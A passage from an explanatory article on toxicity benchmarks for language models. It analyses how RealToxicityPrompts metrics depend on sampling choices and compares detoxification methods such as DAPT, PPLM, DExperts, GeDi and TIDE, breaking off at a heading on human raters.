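Further training on non-toxic text is also called domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT. The researchers took the 2 percent of documents in the web corpus with the lowest Perspective scores, about 150,000 documents, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. The training task is still next-token prediction. Nothing blocks abusive output, but the model's predictions shift towards the language of the new documents. As a check, the researchers also trained a copy on a similar number of the most toxic documents. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose to 0.77, so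 further training can raise toxicity as well as lower it.

Control tokens are markers that label the kind of text that follows. The researchers put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker at the start of each document in a random sample of about 150,000, then trained GPT-2 on those documents. At test time they put the non-toxic marker before every prompt. This had little effect, possibly because the sample was random. Only about 2 percent of the corpus is toxic, so nearly every document would have had the non-toxic marker, which would have given the model almost no information.

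Vocabulary shifting leaves GPT-2's weights alone and learns one extra number for each token, wᵢ, which is high if the token is typical of non-toxic text. It learns these numbers from an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic documents. During generation the logit uᵢ becomes

uᵢ′ = uᵢ + β wᵢ

with β = 3 in these experiments. A token with wᵢ = −0.5 would have its probability multiplied by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, compared with a neutral token. The shift is the same in every sentence, so it can't distinguish an insult from a harmless use of the same word.

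The word filter goes further and bans a list of slurs and other profanity. Since a word can consist of several tokens, the program sets a token's logit to minus infinity only when that token would complete a banned word.

The last method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's activations at each step. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

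| Method | Expected max. toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Control tokens | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

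Even with every listed swear word blocked, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text for 43 percent of the non-toxic prompts. Further training did much better, but it had an advantage because Perspective both selected the training documents and graded the output. PPLM had the lowest toxicity scores, but they were calculated from fewer continuations than the others.

### From one continuation to 25

Suppose each continuation of a prompt has the same chance p of being toxic. The chance that none of k continuations is toxic is (1 − p)^k, because the draws are independent. The chance that at least one is toxic is therefore

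toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance p that one continuation is toxic | Toxicity probability, k = 10 | Toxicity probability, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.6% |

When p is very small, the result is close to k times p. At k = 25, two clean models with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent end up 2.4 points apart, while two very toxic models with rates of 10 and 20 percent end up only 7 points apart. The metric enlarges small percentage-point gaps when p is below about 13 percent and shrinks them above that. The ratio between two models never grows, and at best it stays nearly the same, as it does for 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

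Toxicity probability can make a method look weaker on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones, even when the method removes a similar share of toxic continuations from both. Further training lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts, a cut of about half, and from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic ones, a cut of a third. Assuming equal risk within each group, solving the formula for p gives a fall from 2.6 to 1.0 percent of continuations in the first group and from 8.1 to 3.5 percent in the second, a cut of close to 60 percent in both.

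Expected maximum toxicity obeys a similar rule. For a given prompt, let P(x) be the chance that at least one of k continuations scores above x. Then

expected maximum = ∫₀¹ P(x) dx

so it is the average of P(x) over every possible threshold from 0 to 1, while toxicity probability takes the single threshold 0.5. This is why the two metrics usually move together. With k = 25, the highest score has an even chance of exceeding the level that only 2.7 percent of single continuations exceed. GPT-2's expected maximum of 0.51 is therefore compatible with a much lower average score.

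Sampling more continuations can by itself raise expected maximum toxicity a great deal. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the metric was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. For most of the five models, it passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts. *Aya Model* (2024), which reports both metrics for a multilingual model, warns that they rise with k, the number of continuations.

### When some prompts are riskier than others

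Some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text. If each text generated from prompt i has probability pᵢ of being toxic, the metric is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the prompts. This function is concave in pᵢ, so the metric is lower than it would be if every prompt had the average risk. A dangerous prompt is likely to produce a toxic text within a few samples, and further toxic texts from it add nothing because the metric counts each prompt at most once.

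Uneven risk can also hide an improvement. In each of these invented cases, a method halves the number of toxic texts, from 2 percent of all continuations to 1 percent:

| Where the risk lies | What the method does | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a risk of 2% | Halves the risk of every prompt | 40% | 22% |
| One prompt in ten has a risk of 20%, the rest none | Halves the risk of the dangerous prompts | 10.0% | 9.3% |
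| One prompt in ten has a risk of 20%, the rest none | Makes half of the dangerous prompts completely safe | 10.0% | 5.0% |

In the middle row the model writes half as much toxic text as before, yet a reader would conclude from the results that the method barely works. The toxic fraction, which counts all continuations, would show the improvement in every row. Researchers can report it without scoring any more texts.

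The risk of a toxic continuation seems to vary between prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports a replication that drew one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 small, with the original study's sampling settings. Of the continuations of non-toxic prompts, 4.2 percent scored 0.5 or higher. If every non-toxic prompt carried that risk, 25 continuations would give a toxicity probability of 0.66, but Gehman and colleagues found 0.48. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different subsets of prompts and different versions of Perspective, but uneven risk would produce a gap in this direction.

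Low temperatures make this unevenness extreme. At the temperature of 0.1 that Saglam and Kalogerias used, a prompt produces toxic text almost every time or almost never, so going from their three samples to 25 would change the result much less than the same increase would at temperature 1.

### Was PPLM really the best method?

PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues tested it on only 10,000 prompts and drew ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. Its toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts therefore isn't directly comparable with the 0.23 for further training.

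The formula shows how much this could matter. If every prompt carried equal risk, a value of 0.17 at k = 10 would mean that 1.8 percent of PPLM's continuations were toxic. At k = 25 its toxicity probability would be

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(25/10) ≈ 0.37

which is well above 0.23. This is a calculation from the published figures, not a result in the paper. It is also an upper limit. In the opposite extreme, 17 percent of the prompts would always draw toxic text from PPLM and the rest never would, and more sampling would leave the value at 0.17. The true figure lies somewhere from 0.17 to 0.37, with the result for further training inside that range, so the order of the two methods is unsettled. The same is true on toxic prompts, where PPLM's 0.49 could be as high as 0.81 at k = 25, compared with 0.59 for further training.

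The paper is inconsistent about the number of generations for PPLM. The caption of its results table gives 25 for all methods, while the description of PPLM and the list of its settings both give ten. If the caption is right, the correction is unnecessary. But PPLM also ran on the medium-sized version of GPT-2 and picked each token from the ten most likely ones, while the other methods used the small version and nucleus sampling. Model size probably matters little, because the two unmodified versions had nearly the same toxicity on prompts. The narrower choice of tokens, however, may have removed some abusive words before PPLM had any effect.

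*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later found the reverse order. It used a larger version of GPT-2 and only non-toxic prompts, and drew 25 continuations of each prompt for every method with the same nucleus sampling. The toxicity probability was 0.520 for the unmodified model, 0.518 for PPLM and 0.360 for further training. PPLM, which had appeared to be the best method in 2020, barely reduced toxicity. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, because Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model and chose a different step size after trying settings on twenty prompts. They also tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts, compared with 10,000 for the other methods. Still, their comparison is fairer than the 2020 one, and it suggests that a good part of PPLM's earlier lead came from the way it was sampled.

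### One name, several measurements

Later papers use the same metric names but compute the metrics differently. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts would fall to 0.12 with HELM's five continuations per prompt instead of 25. *Whispering Experts* (2024) keeps the 25 continuations but uses 5,000 random prompts, samples from the 50 most likely tokens, and replaces Perspective, which can change without notice, with a fixed classifier. These changes make its results easier to reproduce but harder to compare with those of other papers.

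Length also matters, because a longer text is more likely to contain an insult. Du and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens. *GLM-130B* (2022), on a bilingual Chinese and English model, allowed 128 but scored only the first complete sentence, because Perspective's score seemed to rise with sentence length. Perspective cannot score empty continuations, so Du and colleagues counted them as 0, reasoning that a chatbot might decline to answer.

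*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) defines "toxicity probability" as the average toxicity score over several outputs, written as a percentage. By that definition, a model could have a value of 20 percent without ever producing a text that scores above 0.5. As Gehman and colleagues use the term, 20 percent means that one prompt in five drew at least one text above 0.5.

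Two papers can report different toxicity probabilities for the same model even when both draw 25 continuations. Gehman and colleagues (2020) measured 0.50 for the largest GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured 0.31 in *DecodingTrust*, a broad set of safety tests for OpenAI's models. The later study used a sample of 1,200 non-toxic prompts and a newer version of Perspective, and the change of version probably accounts for much of the drop.

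### The challenge prompts

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. For 327 of these, the detoxified models did so too. Gehman and colleagues marked the larger group as "challenging" in the dataset, though later papers generally count 1,199 such prompts. They are halves of ordinary web sentences that happened to elicit toxic continuations, although *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes them as intentionally designed to elicit abuse. According to Wang and colleagues, the prompts' own toxicity scores average 0.76 and range from 0.03 to 0.99. At least a tenth of the prompts come from unreliable news sites or from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted.

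The 1,199 challenging prompts are popular largely because they take much less time to run. At 14 seconds for each of 2.5 million continuations, running PPLM on the full benchmark would take about 400 days on the original hardware, while the challenging prompts would take five. They also leave more room for a method to show an effect, which matters when a modern model produces almost nothing toxic on the other prompts. They are easy to select as well, since the evaluation library in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) splits the dataset by the "challenging" mark, and Wang and colleagues released the group as a ready-made test set. Later papers used them partly out of habit. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) justifies its choice by citing earlier papers, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' set to reasoning models, which work through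 a problem in writing before they answer.

The set has a drawback for toxic models, which the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-3 with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Model | Toxicity probability, challenge prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 100% | 30% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1.2% |
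| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.3% |

All three GPT-3 models reached the ceiling on the challenge prompts, so the metric could not have distinguished them even if one had been far more toxic. Davinci was almost certain to score near 100 percent because the prompts were selected for having drawn abusive output from five models, including Davinci. A model that was not used in the selection has an advantage over it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, also tie on the challenge prompts. On the 1,200 non-toxic prompts, GPT-4 produced about four toxic cases and GPT-3.5 about fourteen, so GPT-4's apparent fourfold advantage rests on a difference of about ten cases.

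The ranking of methods can change between easy and hard prompts. In Gehman and colleagues' tests on the whole dataset, further training beat the word filter by a wide margin. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) tested versions of both on the challenge prompts with the largest GPT-2, and the filter did better. Averaged over six kinds of undesirable text, the rate was 27.2 percent with the word filter and 32.8 percent with further training. The model and procedure also differed, so the prompts may not be the only cause. But many challenge prompts break off just before a vulgar word in a stock phrase, and a filter is good at blocking that word.

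A benchmark of hard prompts also doesn't show how often such prompts occur in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 resembles a challenge prompt. Model A writes toxic text for 30 percent of these and for 0.01 percent of ordinary requests. Model B does so for 20 percent and 0.05 percent. B scores better on the benchmark, yet in use about 0.07 percent of its answers are toxic, compared with 0.04 percent for A. This calculation needs the toxicity rate on ordinary requests and the mix of requests that a product receives, and RealToxicityPrompts provides neither. Its non-toxic prompts can't stand in for ordinary requests, because so many of them come from toxic sentences.

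Du and colleagues similarly argue that the dataset as a whole probably does not reflect other kinds of text, because of its sampling and its Reddit links. They add that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for most applications. Gehman and colleagues had autocomplete in mind, where a program finishes a sentence that someone has begun. People who use a chatbot mostly ask questions or give instructions, and Wang and colleagues had to tell GPT-4 to continue the text before they could run the test on it.

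*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such benchmarks unrealistic for this reason. It offers a replacement set of 2,546 prompts filtered from more than a million real conversations with 25 language models. These prompts are much closer to what people type into a chatbot. But they are also a small selection, and a model's score on them would not give the share of toxic answers in the full set of conversations.

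## Steering each word during generation with DExperts

DExperts (short for "decoding-time experts") was first tested in the same 2021 experiments that found almost no effect from PPLM. Like PPLM, it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and intervenes each time the model produces a token. It cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by three quarters, but people who compared the texts saw a much smaller difference. In a 2026 rerun on harder prompts, DExperts hardly helped.

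### Combining three models

DExperts runs three language models side by side. The base model is the one to detoxify. The other two, the expert and the anti-expert, are copies of GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues trained further on online comments. They trained the expert on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

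All three models read the text so far and compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, DExperts draws the next token from

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α sets the strength of the correction. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 after looking at how toxicity and fluency changed with different values. Adding to a logit multiplies a probability, so the rule can also be written as

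new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

A token gains if the expert gives it more probability than the anti-expert does, and loses in the opposite case. Here is an invented example with three tokens and α = 2:

| Token | Base P | Expert P⁺ | Anti-expert P⁻ | (P⁺/P⁻)² | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, harmless | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 0.747 | 60% |
| Second, toxic | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.055 | 4% |
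| Third, harmless | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.450 | 36% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.252. The toxic token's probability falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent, far below the 15 percent that the expert gives it. With α = 1, it would be 12 percent. The correction depends on the context because the expert and anti-expert take the whole text as input, whereas the correction in vocabulary shifting is fixed.

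The expert helps because the anti-expert has learned how people write comments in general, as well as which tokens are toxic. Subtracting only the anti-expert's logits from the base model's would penalise chatty phrasing along with abuse. The expert has learned the same comment style, so the style largely cancels out in z⁺ − z⁻, leaving mainly the difference in toxicity.

Liu and colleagues apply nucleus sampling to the base model before they add the correction. To see why the order matters, suppose the vocabulary also contains a token that makes no sense in the sentence. The base model gives it a probability of 0.001, the expert 0.02 and the anti-expert 0.001. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 20, and its square is 400. Multiplying by the base probability gives 0.4, so the token would end up with about a quarter of the total probability. Cutting the vocabulary down to the base model's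 nucleus first removes it. The drawback is that DExperts can only choose among tokens in that nucleus, so if all of them continue an insult, the correction has no harmless token to promote.

### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that alters some of GPT-2's stored activations before each new token. GPT-2 stores these activations, called keys and values, at each layer for every earlier token and uses them to predict the next one.

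It needs a classifier that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether the text is toxic. Dathathri and colleagues used a single layer and trained it on comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for "non-toxic". The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the keys and values would raise that log-probability fastest. If H is the stored history, ΔH the change to it and g the gradient, the update is

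ΔH ← ΔH + a · g / ‖g‖^γ

where a is the step size and γ controls how far the program rescales the gradient. After three to ten updates, the model computes a new probability distribution from H + ΔH and draws a token from it.

Without limits, the updates would soon produce gibberish that the classifier rates as clean. To prevent this, PPLM penalises distributions that stray far from the original model's. It also raises the new and old distributions to powers such as 0.9 and 0.1, then multiplies them together. The repeated passes through the network make PPLM very slow. Liu and colleagues measured 25 seconds for a continuation of 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds for plain GPT-2 and 0.33 for DExperts with its largest experts.

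The original evidence for PPLM as a detoxification method was mixed. Dathathri and colleagues tried three short prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group. The share of toxic continuations fell from 10 to 6 percent for one prompt and from 12 to 4 percent for another, but rose from 8 to 10 percent for the third. The effect was much larger with adversarial triggers, strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. With these, the toxic share fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent.

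### GeDi: classifying every possible next token

A more direct approach would be to score each possible next token with a toxicity classifier and favour the ones it rates as clean. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to two passes by training one smaller language model on comments that each start with a code marking them as toxic or non-toxic. During generation, this model processes the text twice, once after each code, which gives two probabilities for every possible next token.

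Bayes' rule turns these into a classification. Let x be the text so far plus one candidate token, t its length in tokens, c the non-toxic code and c̄ the toxic one. If both classes are equally common,

P(c | x) = P(x | c)^(s/t) / [P(x | c)^(s/t) + P(x | c̄)^(s/t)]

where s is a scale learned in training, and dividing by t stops long texts from producing extreme values. GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for the token by P(c | x)^ω and rescales. A further filter discards tokens with a low P(c | x), but keeps any token above a set threshold.

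The three-token example shows how GeDi differs from DExperts. If we use the expert's and anti-expert's figures as the two class probabilities and ignore the length scaling, the three tokens have non-toxic probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.60. With ω = 30, the setting that Liu and colleagues used on the developers' recommendation, the toxic token's probability falls almost to zero. But the third token rises from 20 to about 84 percent, and the first, which the base model ranked highest, falls from 50 to about 16 percent. A slight difference between two harmless tokens has reversed the base model's ranking of them, which could well make the text less natural.

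In Krause and colleagues' own test, though, people didn't notice any loss of quality. They rated 100 texts per model, and GeDi lowered GPT-2 XL's average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Ratings of linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Both models always chose the most likely token, with a penalty for repeating words, so the test did not cover random sampling.

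### Results on 10,000 prompts

In their comparison on non-toxic prompts, Liu and colleagues measured fluency as well as toxicity. For fluency, they used perplexity computed with GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the one they were testing.

| Method | Expected max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
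| Expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts (small) | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts produced less toxic text than GeDi, with about half the perplexity. "Small" and "large" refer to the sizes of the expert and anti-expert, which don't have to match the size of the base model. The small pair reduced toxicity slightly more, but the large pair reduced fluency less.

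The expert by itself detoxifies poorly. It was trained on over a million clean comments but still wrote at least one toxic text for 46 percent of the prompts. The anti-expert by itself reduced toxicity much more, but perplexity doubled and the texts became more repetitive. These results support the idea that most of DExperts' detoxification comes from the contrast between the two models.

The anti-expert also needs little data. After three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, DExperts roughly matched GeDi's level of toxicity. The method doesn't need access to the base model's weights either. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's paid service, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

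One reason for caution is that Jigsaw had gathered the labels on the experts' training comments, and Jigsaw's classifier then graded the results. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the results as well.

### Why people saw a smaller difference

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared continuations from DExperts (large) and unmodified GPT-2 Large. They saw 240 pairs, two for each of 120 of the non-toxic prompts. Three workers read each pair and either chose the less toxic text or called it a tie. They chose DExperts only 10 percentage points more often than GPT-2. They found the two equally fluent, despite DExperts' higher perplexity.

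The drop from 0.520 to 0.128 is not directly comparable with the much smaller difference the workers found. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, meaning it scores above 0.5, while the workers compared one continuation from each model at a time. If every prompt carried equal risk, the published figures would imply that about 2.9 percent of GPT-2's continuations were toxic and about 0.5 percent of DExperts'. In roughly 97 of 100 random pairs, neither text would be toxic. A worker who looked only for clearly toxic text would therefore call nearly all pairs ties, and DExperts would win by only two or three percentage points.

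So the workers saw a larger difference than this calculation predicts. They probably also distinguished between texts that were merely unpleasant, or recognised abuse that Perspective missed. Uneven risk across prompts would also raise the expected lead, since the average share of toxic continuations would then exceed 2.9 percent.

The human comparison supports the claim that DExperts made GPT-2 less toxic, but it can't confirm the size of the reduction. At a rate of 2.9 percent, only about seven of the 240 GPT-2 continuations would be toxic. DExperts' lead is also uncertain. If the workers had picked a winner in 30 percent of the pairs, and the pairs were independent, a 10-point lead would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

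### The disagreement over PPLM

PPLM lowered expected maximum toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.520 in this comparison, but from 0.51 to 0.32 in the earlier one by Gehman and colleagues. Several things differed between the two experiments:

| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that PPLM steered | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Unmodified model in the comparison | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
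| Toxicity classifier | The one PPLM's developers released | Retrained on the same data to fit the larger model |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 for PPLM, 25 for the unmodified model | 25 for both |
| Choice of tokens | Ten most likely for PPLM, nucleus for the unmodified model | Nucleus for both |
| Prompts for PPLM | 10,000, both toxic and non-toxic | 1,000 non-toxic |

The number of prompts can't explain the conflict. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of about 0.2 between them, the average has a standard error of only about 0.006, so the later study could have missed a drop of 0.01 by chance, but not one of 0.19.

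The smaller number of continuations in the earlier study also cannot fully explain PPLM's lower toxicity probability, because even the largest possible correction would leave it below the unmodified model's. Gehman and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the narrower choice of tokens by sampling from unmodified GPT-2 Medium in the same way. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop came from PPLM.

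The later study may instead have underestimated PPLM, because it tuned the method on only twenty prompts. When about half of the prompts produce a toxic text, a toxicity probability measured on twenty prompts has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the search over five step sizes and four numbers of updates could easily have missed the best setting. The updates did have some effect on the text, since perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.58. The retrained classifier may have pushed the model toward text that Perspective did not score as less toxic.

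Dathathri and colleagues' original results partly fit both studies. PPLM greatly reduced toxicity when a trigger made toxic text very likely, but its effects on three ordinary prompts were small and inconsistent. Liu and colleagues tested only non-toxic prompts, where PPLM might be expected to help least. But Gehman and colleagues found a large drop in toxicity on non-toxic prompts as well, so the choice of prompts alone does not explain why the two studies differ.

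### The 2026 replication

Surana and colleagues retested DExperts with the original small expert and anti-expert, this time on GPT-2 Small. They lowered α from 2 to 1.5 because the text had become repetitive, and added a penalty for repeated words. With one continuation per prompt, the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 4.2 percent to zero, which they describe as a 100 percent safety rate.

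A model that produces no toxic texts in a sample may still have a small risk of producing them. The 2021 toxicity probability of 0.118 for DExperts (small) corresponds to about 0.5 percent of single continuations being toxic, if all prompts carry equal risk. At that rate, a test on 200 prompts would produce one toxic text on average, and none about 37 percent of the time. Surana and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used, so their result could be compatible with the same small risk.

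Surana and colleagues also tried prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs or swearing. DExperts kept 98.5 percent of continuations below a toxicity score of 0.5. They interpret the drop from 100 percent as a weakness against implicit hate, which is plausible because the anti-expert was trained mostly on open abuse. But they did not run unmodified GPT-2 on these prompts, so the experiment does not show how much DExperts helped. Perspective is also poor at recognising implicit hate, so the true share of hateful text may be well above 1.5 percent.

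DExperts slowed generation much more in the replication than in the original study. Generation took 2.0 seconds with DExperts and 0.2 without, a tenfold increase, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a factor of two to three and a half. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so the rest of the slowdown probably came from the software or from the limited memory that Surana and colleagues mention. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds, but the continuations there could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which would by itself raise 2.0 seconds to 3.0. Surana and colleagues suggest that the method uses more computation on difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same amount of work for every token.

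### Estimating the gradient by trial

TIDE, the 2026 method from Saglam and Kalogerias, resembles PPLM in that it follows a gradient towards less toxic text. PPLM has to compute its gradient through the network and the classifier, so it can't use a service like Perspective, which returns only a score. TIDE estimates the gradient by trial. Let X be the vectors that represent the prompt, and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from them. TIDE adds N random changes Uᵢ, scaled by a small number μ, and computes

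g = (1/N) Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ · Uᵢ

Each random change that raised the score contributes to g in proportion to the rise. TIDE then moves X a fixed distance along −g. For GPT-2 Large, N was 8, so each round required nine continuations. If the vectors drift too far from the original prompt, TIDE pulls them back. It stops once the score is below 0.5 or after ten rounds.

Saglam and Kalogerias reran the competing methods instead of copying old scores, though PPLM was not among them. These are some of their results for GPT-2 Large on the 1,199 challenge prompts, with three continuations per prompt at temperature 0.1:

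| Method | Expected max. toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, weaker setting | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DExperts now barely improves on the unmodified model, and GeDi does far better, the reverse of their order in 2021. Saglam and Kalogerias do not explain this, but the low temperature is a likely cause, as it was for SASA. Suppose the base model gives an abusive token a probability of 0.5 and a harmless one 0.3, and the DExperts correction favours the harmless token by a factor of eight. At temperature 1, the correction makes the harmless token about five times as likely as the abusive one. But if the program applies a temperature of 0.1 to the base model before adding the correction, the abusive token is 165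 times as likely as the harmless one before the correction and still about 20 times as likely after it.

If the program adds the correction first, a low temperature would instead make the harmless token almost certain. Whether DExperts works at all could therefore depend on the order of these two operations. Perplexity barely changed in this rerun, which suggests that DExperts seldom changed the text. GeDi raises the non-toxic probabilities to the power of 30, so in the earlier three-token example the difference between 0.6 and 0.3 becomes a factor of about a billion, enough to overcome a lead of 165 to 1.

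Saglam and Kalogerias also ran a test at temperature 1 with 25 continuations per prompt, the sampling settings Liu and colleagues had used. TIDE lowered toxicity probability from 0.991 to zero, and RAD at its strongest setting lowered it to 0.226. TIDE had to average eight continuations for every score, or 72 per round, and its perplexity was higher than RAD's (13.98 against 12.22). Saglam and Kalogerias left DExperts and GeDi out of this test, so the 2026 figures do not show how DExperts performs on the challenge prompts under the conditions Liu and colleagues designed it for.

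TIDE's lead over RAD also depends on which classifier scores the texts. With Perspective scoring GPT-2 Large's texts, expected maximum toxicity was 0.156 for TIDE and 0.209 for the RAD setting with similar perplexity. With Detoxify, which TIDE had not used while running, the same texts scored 0.114 and 0.121, so the gap shrank from 0.053 to 0.007. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, the gap remained wide under both classifiers.

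On easier prompts, there was little toxicity for any method to remove. Saglam and Kalogerias also used BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts for studying bias, where GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity was only 0.059 before detoxification. DExperts lowered it to 0.052 and GeDi to 0.051. Still, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 1.4 to 0.8 percent, a drop of about 140 prompts.

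## DeepMind's filtering experiments and what human raters saw

When a model produces almost no toxic text, many of the texts that a classifier still flags are the classifier's mistakes. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at Google's AI lab DeepMind used simple filters to push the usual toxicity scores almost to zero, then asked people to read the output. The raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but they found most of the remaining high-scoring texts harmless.

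### Two filters and PPLM

The baseline was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. To filter the training data, Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85 percent of the documents, 0.1 left 57 percent, and 0.05 left 22 percent. Only 0.6 percent of C4 scores 0.5 or more, so Perspective rated nearly everything the strictest filter deleted as probably harmless.

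Welbl and colleagues also tested PPLM and their output filter, which draws up to four continuations and keeps the first that a separate classifier rates as clean. The table gives toxicity probabilities, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Setting | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
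| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM alone | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter alone | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Combining the training filter, the output filter and PPLM reduced toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.16 to 0.00 without a prompt. The output filter alone did better than the strictest training filter and needed no retraining, although it can take four times as long to generate a text. Adding PPLM to the two filters made no visible difference on prompts.

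Welbl and colleagues describe the result of 0.01 on non-toxic prompts as a 17-fold improvement on the best earlier one, the 0.17 that Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-2 with PPLM. But 0.01 is a rounded figure. The unrounded one could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would make the improvement anywhere from 11-fold to 34-fold. The two experiments also used different models, and probably different numbers of continuations.

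Welbl and colleagues doubted that reducing such low scores further would mean much, because the scores come from an imperfect classifier. In a blog post about the work, they wrote that they seemed to have "exhausted this metric" for text generated without a prompt.

Part of the remaining toxicity came from the benchmark's 20-token limit, which can cut a word in half and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and dropped any unfinished sentence at the end. On non-toxic prompts, the baseline's toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.37, while the model with the strictest training filter fell from 0.17 to 0.04. The filter therefore appeared to remove 61 percent of the toxicity in the short texts and 89 percent in the longer ones. Fragments and missing context probably accounted for much of what Perspective still flagged in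 the filtered model's short texts.

The output filter suggests something similar. Four toxic continuations in a row should be very rare on a non-toxic prompt, so when Perspective flagged a text that had passed the filter, the usual reason was probably that the two classifiers disagreed. Only human readers could tell whether the filter had missed some abuse or Perspective had flagged a harmless text.

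### How the raters worked

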